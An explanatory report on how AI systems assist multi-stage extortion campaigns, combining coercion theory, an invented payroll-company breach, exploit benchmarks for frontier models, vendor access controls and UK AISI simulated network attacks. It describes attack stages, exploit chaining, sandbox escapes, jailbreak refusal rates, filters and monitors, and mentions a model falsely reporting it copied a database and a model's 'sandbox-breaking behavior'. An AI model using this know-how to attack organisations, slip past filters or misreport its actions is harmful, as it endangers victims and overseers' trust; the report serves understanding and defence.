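# How AI Is Used to Exploit Security Vulnerabilities in Multi-Stage Coercion Campaigns

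## What a coercion campaign is and where AI enters it

A coercion campaign is a planned series of steps to gain leverage over a person or an institution and then use a threat to force a payment or an action. In the criminal form described in most incident reports, attackers break into a company's computers, steal data it wants to keep private or lock data it needs, and demand money. Criminals did this for years without AI, but AI systems now do parts of the work. In 2025, an attacker used a commercial coding agent in a data-extortion campaign against 17 organisations.

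An invented case serves to name the stages. A payroll company with ninety employees pays the wages of some four hundred small businesses.

1. Choosing targets. The attackers want firms that can pay and that hold other people's data. They list companies that run a certain remote-access product with a known flaw, look up revenues, and put the payroll company near the top.
2. Initial access, the first foothold in a victim's systems. The company never installed the fix for the product, and the attackers get in on a Thursday night.
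3. Lateral movement, the spread from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. The first machine holds nothing worth stealing, but it gives the attackers a way to the file server.
4. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of the network. By Sunday the attackers have 300 gigabytes.
5. Finding leverage in the data. Most of it is invoices and holiday rotas. Somebody, or something, has to read it. Two items turn out to matter: the salaries and bank details of several thousand people, and an email thread in which two directors agree not to tell clients about an earlier leak.
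6. The demand. On Monday the company receives a sum, a deadline, a sample of the salary file and a threat to publish the rest.
7. Negotiation. The company asks for proof, pleads poverty and plays for time. The attackers come down by a third.
8. Carrying out or dropping the threat. If the company pays, the attackers promise to delete their copy. If it refuses, they publish, sell the data to someone else, or lose interest.

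This is data extortion, a demand backed by the threat to publish or sell stolen data. If the attackers had also encrypted the file server, the software they used would be ransomware. The political scientist Jenny Jun calls the combination of the two threats double extortion in *The Political Economy of Ransomware* (2021). Real campaigns don't always follow the list. Some attackers buy their initial access from other criminals, and some never look at what they stole.

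### What a threat needs in order to work

An attacker can do everything up to exfiltration without the company's cooperation, but someone at the company has to authorise payment. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling built his theory of coercion on this difference between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Brute force succeeds when it is used, but the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because only harm the victim can still avoid gives them a reason to act.

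Schelling had armies and governments in mind, but much of his argument also applies to the payroll company. A coercer has to know what the other side values and fears, which is why someone reads the stolen files. The victim has to know what the coercer wants and believe that the harm depends on its own behaviour. Schelling also noted that coercers often show their power to hurt by doing some of the harm, which is the purpose of the salary file sample.

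In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make someone act. A compellent threat needs a deadline, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. If the deadline is too soon, the victim cannot comply, and if it is too late, the victim has no need to. Compellent demands also tend to be vague about how much is enough. Extortion for money largely avoids this problem because it demands a specific sum, but the victim still needs assurance that the coercer won't come back for more. Schelling argued that a coercer can hardly prove this in advance except through a long record of kept promises, and he remarked in passing that ordinary blackmailers have the same trouble.

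Political scientists later applied these ideas to computer networks, for example in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017). *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) sets out four conditions for successful coercion. The coercer must communicate clearly what it wants and what will happen if the target refuses. The threat must be credible, so the coercer needs both the capability and the will to carry it out. The harm to the target must outweigh whatever it gains by holding out. And the coercer must reassure the target that compliance will end the matter, which Lonergan and Poznansky think is perhaps the hardest part.

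A little arithmetic shows how the conditions hang together. Let L be the victim's loss if the attackers carry out the threat, and R the ransom. Let p be the chance that they carry it out if the victim refuses, and q the chance that they do so anyway after payment. Refusal then costs pL on average, and payment costs R + qL, so payment is the cheaper course only when

R < (p − q) × L

Suppose publication would cost the payroll company £2 million, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.3. The company should pay at most £1 million. If it hears that these attackers sell the data regardless of payment, and q rises to 0.7, the maximum falls to £200,000, even though the break-in was just as skilful. The formula leaves out the law, insurers and the chance of a second demand, among other things, but it shows that doubts about the attackers' promise to withhold the data hurt them as much as doubts about their threat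 to publish it.

Victims seem to reason this way to some extent. *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks* (Voce and Morgan, 2026), a paper for the Australian Institute of Criminology, concluded that victims can make rational decisions even under heightened stress and emotion. There is similar evidence from the Netherlands. *University of Twente Maps Decision-Making Process for Ransomware Victims* (Dissent, 2024) summarised an analysis by Tom Meurs and his colleagues of 481 attacks, drawn from police records and from a company that helps victims respond to incidents. Organisations with recoverable backups were often better able to avoid paying. Victims paid more if they had insurance or if the attackers had exfiltrated data. This is roughly what the inequality predicts, because a backup reduces the loss from encryption but not the loss from publication. The sample misses victims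 who told neither the police nor the response company, and those who settle quietly may well behave differently.

### Why states find it harder than criminals

Researchers who study governments have mostly concluded that cyber operations are poor instruments of coercion. A state that threatens another with a cyberattack has to show that it can carry one out, but showing too much gives the attack away. Jun calls this the cyber commitment problem and cites North Korea's threat in 2014 to attack South Korean power plants unless the South met its demands by Christmas. The South locked the plants down, monitored them around the clock and ran drills, in effect testing whether the North would follow through. Lonergan and Poznansky add that targets struggle to tell who is behind an operation, and that most operations do little damage and are reversible. Borghard and Lonergan point out in *Cyber Operations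 as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that a state may not have a usable capability when it wants one, and cannot be sure of the effect if it does.

Some of this criticism applies to coercion in general. Lonergan and Poznansky observe that sanctions and bombing campaigns also fail routinely, and that leaders use weak tools because strong ones cost too much. Lonergan reviewed the academic literature and US policy debates up to 2024 and found that many American officials remain optimistic about cyber coercion despite little evidence of its success, according to Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026).

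Criminal extortion of firms looks like a counterexample, and Jun explains why. Ransomware crews need to stay hidden only until they encrypt. The encryption then proves their capability, and the victim cannot undo it the way it could patch a flaw. The harm continues without further effort from the attacker, whereas a besieging army has to be fed every day. The attacker can also offer to restore everything, while a bomber can only offer to spare what is still standing. Lonergan and Poznansky count reversibility among the weaknesses of cyber operations and Jun counts it as a strength, but they mean different things. Lonergan and Poznansky mean damage that the victim can repair alone, which gives the attacker little leverage, while Jun means damage that only the attacker can repair, which the attacker can demand payment to reverse.

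Criminal extortion also differs from state coercion in more mundane ways. A firm can pay quickly and quietly, and it rarely has the means to hit back. Criminals also don't need any particular victim to give in, so a group that collects from one victim in ten may still do well, whereas a government policy that succeeded that rarely would be a failure. Jun herself doubts that the gap between states and criminals is fundamental, and expects that states could use encryption to win small concessions.

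Her argument is about encryption, and only part of it applies when attackers steal data without encrypting it. They can still prove that they have the data by sharing a sample, but nobody can prove to a victim who pays that every copy is gone. Theft-only extortion therefore depends heavily on the attacker's reputation. Max Smeets argued in a 2024 conference talk, *The Ransomware Trust Paradox*, that ransomware gangs cannot be profitable without their victims' trust, and that they depend on journalists and security companies to spread word of their reliability. When an international police operation seized the LockBit group's servers and website in February 2024, it also wrecked the group's reputation, according to Smeets's research as reported in Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*. A newcomer with a capable AI system but no track record would presumably face the same lack of trust from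 the start.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they are not permitted to do. An exploit is a working method or program that uses one. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit take different skills, since many flaws crash a program without giving an attacker control over it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has no fix yet. Once a fix exists, the flaw becomes an N-day, like the one used against the payroll company. N stands for the number of days since the fix came out, and the flaw stays dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed it.

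Zero-days cause a small share of the damage, though they get most of the attention. A War on the Rocks article about how states might use them to make threats acknowledges that they account for a small but growing fraction of operations. Many intruders need no exploit, only a stolen password or an employee who believes a false message. So a model's ability to discover zero-days does not translate directly into more extortion. A model that turns newly published fixes into exploits within hours might matter more to firms like the payroll company, which take weeks to install updates.

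A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot act on a network by itself. To make an AI agent, developers put the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and run it in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then chooses another action, and the loop continues until it reaches the goal or someone stops it. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the harness also stores notes that later steps can retrieve. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal et al., 2026) describes this cycle as planning, acting, reflecting and improving. It also describes a version in which a coordinator assigns subtasks to specialised agents that share a memory.

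They also grade AI systems by autonomy on a scale from 0 to 4. The right-hand column below applies their grades to the payroll case.

| Level | What the system does | An example from the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives a fixed output for a fixed input | Sorts stolen files into "financial" and "other" |
| 1 | Follows an explicit instruction in a single step | Translates the demand when an attacker asks |
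| 2 | Uses tools in a preset order | Searches the stolen files by a fixed routine and summarises the hits |
| 3 | Plans, acts and reflects with little oversight | Receives the goal of reaching the file server and picks its own route |
| 4 | Plans, acts and learns continuously | Runs one campaign after another and adjusts to what earned money |

The scale grades systems, so one campaign can involve several levels at once. An agent might handle lateral movement at level 3 while a person writes every line of the negotiation. Lazer and colleagues expect agents to speed up reconnaissance, exploitation, coordination and the deception of employees, but they base this on a survey of other people's work, not on measurements of criminal practice. Finding leverage may be the stage that gains most from AI, because reading 300 gigabytes of stolen files is slow and dull. Until recently, an attacker had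 to hire someone to do it or skip it.

### How much it did, how much it added, and whether anyone paid

Reports of AI-assisted crime tend to conflate autonomy, uplift and success. Autonomy is the share of decisions and actions in an operation that the AI system takes without a person. Uplift is how much AI increases what an attacker achieves, or reduces the time or money it takes. Success is whether the victim gave in.

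They come apart easily. An agent could carry out the whole payroll break-in alone and add almost nothing, if the attacker was an old hand who would have finished the same job that weekend with ordinary tools. Or a person could take every decision and still gain a great deal, because the model read contracts in a language the attacker doesn't know and picked out the clause that would embarrass the client. And an operation with plenty of both can end without a penny, because the directors decided to own up to the earlier leak and let the attackers publish. (The employees whose bank details are now public would not call that a failure of the attack. Coercion can fail and the damage still be done.)

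Uplift is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with the same attacker working without AI, which no real incident provides. It also depends on the attacker's experience, since help that greatly improves a beginner's chances may only save an experienced crew an afternoon.

### Where the evidence comes from

Laboratory tests come closest to answering the uplift question. Researchers put a model in a cyber range, a simulated network built to test attackers or defenders. They record every action, repeat the run, and can give a control group of people the same task without AI. But many ranges have no defender who notices and responds, and unlike a real attacker, their builders know that a route to the goal exists. The tests also have no real victim, so they provide very little evidence of whether a threat would work. The model's developer often runs or pays for the test, and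 has reasons to want the model to look both capable and safe.

AI developers also hold the logs of their customers' accounts. These logs are the best source for judging how autonomously a model acted, because they contain the attacker's instructions, the model's replies and the order of events. But a developer cannot see what the attacker did with other tools, and usually cannot tell whether a victim paid. The logs can also contain false reports from the model, such as a claim that it copied a database when it did not. The developer alone decides which cases to publish, while also selling defences against them.

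Attackers sometimes leave their own server open to the internet, and a security company finds their tools, notes and chat histories on it. This material is valuable because nobody prepared it for an audience, but it overrepresents careless attackers. The company also has to work out which files the attackers used, which were experiments, and whether a boast in a chat about a paid ransom is true.

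Unless the intruders wiped the records, investigators can tell from a victim's machines that a break-in happened, and often when and how. It is much harder to tell whether the intruders used AI, because a command looks the same whether a person or a model issued it. Investigators infer a model's involvement from circumstantial signs, such as actions too fast for a person or unusually thorough comments in the code, but a conventional script can act that fast and a careful programmer can write such comments. Many investigators also work for firms that sell protection, which have a commercial reason to report AI use because it attracts more attention.

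Surveys cover far more victims than any of these and can be used to count ransom payments. Jun cites one in which 51 per cent of 5,000 IT managers in 26 countries said that their organisation had suffered a ransomware attack within the past year. That figure depends on who agreed to answer and what each manager counted as an attack, and companies that paid have reason to keep quiet about it. Surveys are close to useless for measuring the use of AI, because a manager who receives a ransom demand can seldom tell whether AI wrote it.

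## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

The attackers in the payroll case got in with a working exploit for a flaw the company had not fixed. Until 2026, language models could rarely write such an exploit for well-defended software. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, can do it often enough that both companies restricted access to the models' full hacking ability and let selected defenders use it first.

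### From a flaw to a working exploit

Suppose the payroll company's remote-access product uses the length stated in each incoming message without checking it. A researcher who notices this in the code has found a flaw. If she can write a message that crashes the product, she has a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real and that outsiders can trigger it. To exploit the flaw, she would have to make the product carry out her instructions instead of crashing.

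Software makers have spent decades making vulnerabilities harder to exploit. Operating systems load programs at random places in memory, so an attacker first has to work out where things are. Browsers run code from web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off area that limits the damage the code can do. An attacker therefore gains control in stages. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits the process into 16 separately tested abilities in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside the sandbox, reading and writing memory outside it, and running code of the attacker's choice.

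A model can get through the early tiers largely by reading source code. The later tiers depend on what a program's memory looks like while it runs, which the source code doesn't show. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) add in *ExploitGym* that an attacker usually has to chain several partial successes and defeat a series of defences, which human experts still find hard. The exploit also has to be reliable, because an attacker may get only one attempt, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in an Anthropic post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

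### Benchmarks since 2024

Results from 2024 are dated, but they show where models started. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 publicly known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them (87 per cent) when given their official descriptions, but only one (7 per cent) without the descriptions. GPT-3.5, open models and commercial scanners exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The sample of 15 flaws was tiny and included no closed-source software. The survey also covers a follow-up by Fang's group, in which teams of cooperating agents exploited vulnerabilities that nobody had described to them.

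Larger benchmarks followed, including Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles with planted flaws, and CVE-Bench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications. The best agents could exploit 13 per cent of the CVE-Bench vulnerabilities at its launch. In *CyberGym* (2025), agents write proofs of concept for 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects, working from a short description of each flaw. The best agents succeeded on about 20 per cent at launch, and the work also uncovered 34 zero-days.

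These tests no longer separate the strongest models well. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge, and Wang and colleagues wrote a month later that frontier models perform strongly on many older benchmarks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym, gives agents 920 flaws to find, prove and patch, but doesn't require them to exploit any.

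ExploitGym tests exploitation directly. Wang and colleagues collected 898 vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a protected secret. The results below come from runs with standard defences and the models' own safeguards disabled.

| Model | Working exploits, out of 898 | Average minutes per task | Average cost per task |
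|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 102 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 70 | $34.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 104 | $25.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 67 | $21.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 76 | $9.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 14 | $3.40 |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 4 | 118 | $6.39 |

Mythos Preview's score of 157 is only 17 per cent of the total, but it is ten times that of Opus 4.6. The score excludes exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one. Including those, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times, and the choice of flaw would matter little to an attacker. Success rates fell substantially when Wang and colleagues switched on the standard defences. Opus 4.7 spent so little time per task that its score probably reflects how early it stopped more than what it could do. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, but Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus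 4.6 itself.

ExploitBench tests agents with the defences left on. Lee and Brumley gave each agent 41 known V8 flaws, one at a time, along with the fix for each. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but in the main test only GPT-5.5 of these hijacked the program's execution, and only for one flaw. Mythos Preview managed to run its own code for 18 of the 41 flaws. One of its exploits worked almost every time, whereas the published exploits for that flaw depended on luck. Lee had discussed the same approach with the writer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

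### What Anthropic found with Mythos Preview

When a benchmark is made of known flaws, a model may remember the answers from its training data. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore had the model look for zero-days. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and had many copies of the model search it, each starting from a different file. Each copy guessed at a possible flaw, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report. Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

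The post claims zero-days in every major operating system and every major browser, and thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most are errors in how programs handle memory, which Anthropic's team chose partly because a tool can confirm them automatically. The team describes three in detail: a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and one in an unnamed program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

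These are selected examples, and they show more about finding flaws than about exploiting them. The OpenBSD flaw lets an outsider crash a machine but not control it. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and Mythos Preview tried and failed to build a working exploit for the virtual-machine flaw.

The post has better evidence on exploitation elsewhere. Opus 4.6 had earlier found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and it turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The 181 are successful attempts, not different flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed all of the flaws. In another test, the team ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6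 took control of none. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but that may not matter to an attacker who can afford 7,000 runs.

There was little outside confirmation at first. Contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic extrapolated from this to more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic hired the contractors and sent them the most severe reports first, so the 198 are not a random sample. Software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities when the post appeared, so there was little for anyone else to inspect. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed reports so that it can later prove it had them in April, but these do not show that the reports are correct.

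The post's evidence on uplift is an anecdote in which Anthropic engineers without formal security training left the model running overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried this and got no exploit.

Cheng and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on flaws in 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. It exploited all of them and took $35 million in simulation, about 75 per cent more than the next-best model. In Schelling's terms, this is brute force rather than coercion, because a thief who can empty the contract doesn't need to threaten its owner.

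### From a published fix to an exploit

Once a fix is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. That used to take scarce experts weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more for 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much models shorten the time needed to turn a published fix into an exploit. They gave six Anthropic models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 14 and a working exploit for eight. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes had been public in its source repository for a median of 19 days before users received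 them in a release.

Windows is harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview was tested on 21 flaws in the core of the system and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The other models built none. The work cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of the devices in a fleet. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and built a full exploit for one. Companies that use such ratings to decide what to patch first may have to reconsider that practice.

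Both tests cover only part of a break-in. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's JavaScript engine alone. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine, so they would not have helped the payroll company's attackers until after Thursday night. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers in a real campaign also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

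### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a dangerous capability requires. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model.

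Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, less than four months after Lee and Brumley reported that Mythos Preview had scored 18 out of 41. OpenAI didn't fully trust Astra's result because the model might have seen the benchmark's vulnerabilities in training, so it assembled 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. On these, Astra ran its own code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

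OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an unprivileged user full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can exploit well-defended software. It is less clear that Astra can do so in "many" systems "without human intervention". The announcement describes one JavaScript engine, one browser and one operating system, and names neither the browser nor the operating system. It also omits the number of failed attempts and how much the experts steered Astra. The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, but it also advertised the model. The second condition received some outside support in December, when the UK AI Security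 Institute reported that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Anthropic has released stronger models since Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. These are Anthropic's own figures, and memory could explain some of the rediscoveries, an objection Carlini and colleagues raised in April. Mozilla's experience is harder to explain by memory. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said that each round of scanning with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2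 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so it is not a neutral judge.

### Who gets access

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Instead, it gave early access through a programme called Project Glasswing to large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that look after critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, and that Anthropic was expanding the programme.

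By November Anthropic was restricting access to one version of a model instead of the whole model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its filters block requests to write exploits or to test a network by attacking it, and Anthropic sends those requests to the older Opus 4.8. Organisations can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program. Business customers outside the program can still use Mythos to scan code for flaws through the Claude Security product.

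OpenAI split access in a similar way. It released Astra broadly on 3 September with "significantly strengthened" protections, but gave the advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers and then, more widely, to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters are meant to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, and monitors check for attacks that the model starts without being asked.

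Such filters miss some harmful requests and block some legitimate ones. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A large bank can apply for special access, but the one-person consultancy that looks after the payroll company's network is more likely to be affected by the filters.

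### Whether the head start helps defenders

Carlini and colleagues argue for early access by citing the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had worried they would, but defenders now rely on them to protect essential software. Anthropic expects language models to follow the same course, though the period before defenders gain the advantage may be tumultuous. Early access is meant to shorten that period, but it can do so only if defenders repair software faster than attackers obtain comparable models.

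Repairs have been slow. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's findings since April. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes on 2 November. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Of the 7,349 findings with public entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Garrity also counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. He knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

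Some of these numbers support his conclusion better than others. His count of 442 catalogue entries is twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger lags. Attackers have exploited few of the flaws Glasswing disclosed, but that doesn't count against it, since its purpose was to prevent exploitation. VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers use, so it benefits if people believe that most vulnerabilities don't matter. But the backlog is real. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 4,866 flaws that software maintainers had heard about and that remained open in the ledger, after excluding fixes, duplicates, withdrawals and 193 reports not yet sent.

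False positives add to the work of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic claims that 94.2 per cent of its findings are real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. One project's results can't refute an average over thousands, and curl may be unusually clean. Still, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October, and said the bottleneck was its human capacity to check them. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, and launched a scanner that lets maintainers do the checking themselves.

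A company can fix flaws faster in code it owns. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic now also doubts that finding flaws one at a time is enough. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, it advises defenders to reduce the amount of code that outsiders can reach, which protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. For example, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for remote access, put about a fifth of its code out of reach of users who have not logged in.

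How much time defenders have depends on how soon open models catch up, because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filters. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months. This may have happened sooner. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 reached that level. By his account, it had been out for more than a month by early October, which would put it about five months behind Mythos Preview.

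The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an open model from DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of the tasks in two tests with simulated company networks, while OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model completed 81 per cent. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3.

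In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states. Lambert at first drew a reassuring conclusion from GLM-5.3, an open model of similar strength that had been public for weeks without such a disaster. Then came a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". Lambert still mostly stands by his argument, but he is nervous about it and admits that he is no security expert. The quiet weeks and the wave of disclosures are both weak evidence, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and defenders may simply be finding more flaws.

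There is some direct evidence of criminals using AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day exploit that criminals had planned to use on many victims at once. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. Google believed that the model was not its own Gemini, and that Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. The flaw was an exception that the maker of a popular administration tool had written into the login check, not a memory error. The exploit used it to skip the second step of two-factor authentication, but the criminals would still have needed a valid password for each system.

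## Simulated network attacks at the UK AI Security Institute

A working exploit got the payroll company's attackers onto one machine, but they still had to find the file server and copy 300 gigabytes from it. Exploit benchmarks don't test these later steps. To measure them, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges in which a model has to take over a whole simulated network. AISI is a government organisation founded in 2023 that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems.

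### Why a campaign is harder than an exploit

An agent inside a network has to follow a plan through dozens of steps that depend on one another. It may need a password from one machine to access the next, and it has to remember later where it found that password and what it was for.

Suppose a campaign has 32 independent steps, the agent has the same chance p of getting each one right, and the first failure ends the run. The agent then finishes with probability p³², shown in the middle column of the table. The right-hand column shows the probability of finishing if the agent can try each step a second time.

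| Chance of success per try | Finishes all 32 steps, one try each | Finishes all 32 steps, two tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

An agent that gets nine steps in ten right would finish only about one run in 29 if it had one try per step. A second try would greatly raise that rate, because the agent would then fail a step only if both tries failed, which happens one time in a hundred.

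Real agents fit neither column well. They can often retry many times, but only if they notice that something went wrong. Some steps are much harder than others, so repeated runs may stop at the same obstacle. An early mistake can also hide later opportunities. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) analyses the logs of several AI attack systems that failed on simulated networks. (Most of the team work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Lucas works at Anthropic.) In the best of these systems, a model wrote its own commands, using instructions that a human expert had helped to draft. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 per cent of the tasks it attempted were irrelevant to the goal. When it attempted a relevant task, it often got the commands wrong. A failed exploit then put more than one machine out of reach, because the model could not see any flaws further along the route.

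These systems also struggled with memory. After 108 commands in one run, the model had accumulated 54,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One command had returned 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think such clutter probably makes it hard for a model to keep track of its plan. Another system found some web servers, tried three exploits unrelated to them, and gave up.

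AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how AISI and the security company Irregular compared older and newer models in much longer runs than usual. Many earlier models had soon stopped making progress because they lost track of the situation and could not recover from failures. Later models recovered better, and from November 2025 leading models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

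According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a long run gives an agent time to explore and fix its mistakes. In the March tests, however, the average cost per success fell as the budget grew and then rose again. AISI had expected this because, beyond some point, extra money only prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or reached a dead end.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-documented range is The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with a foothold, so the range corresponds to what the payroll company's attackers did after Thursday night.

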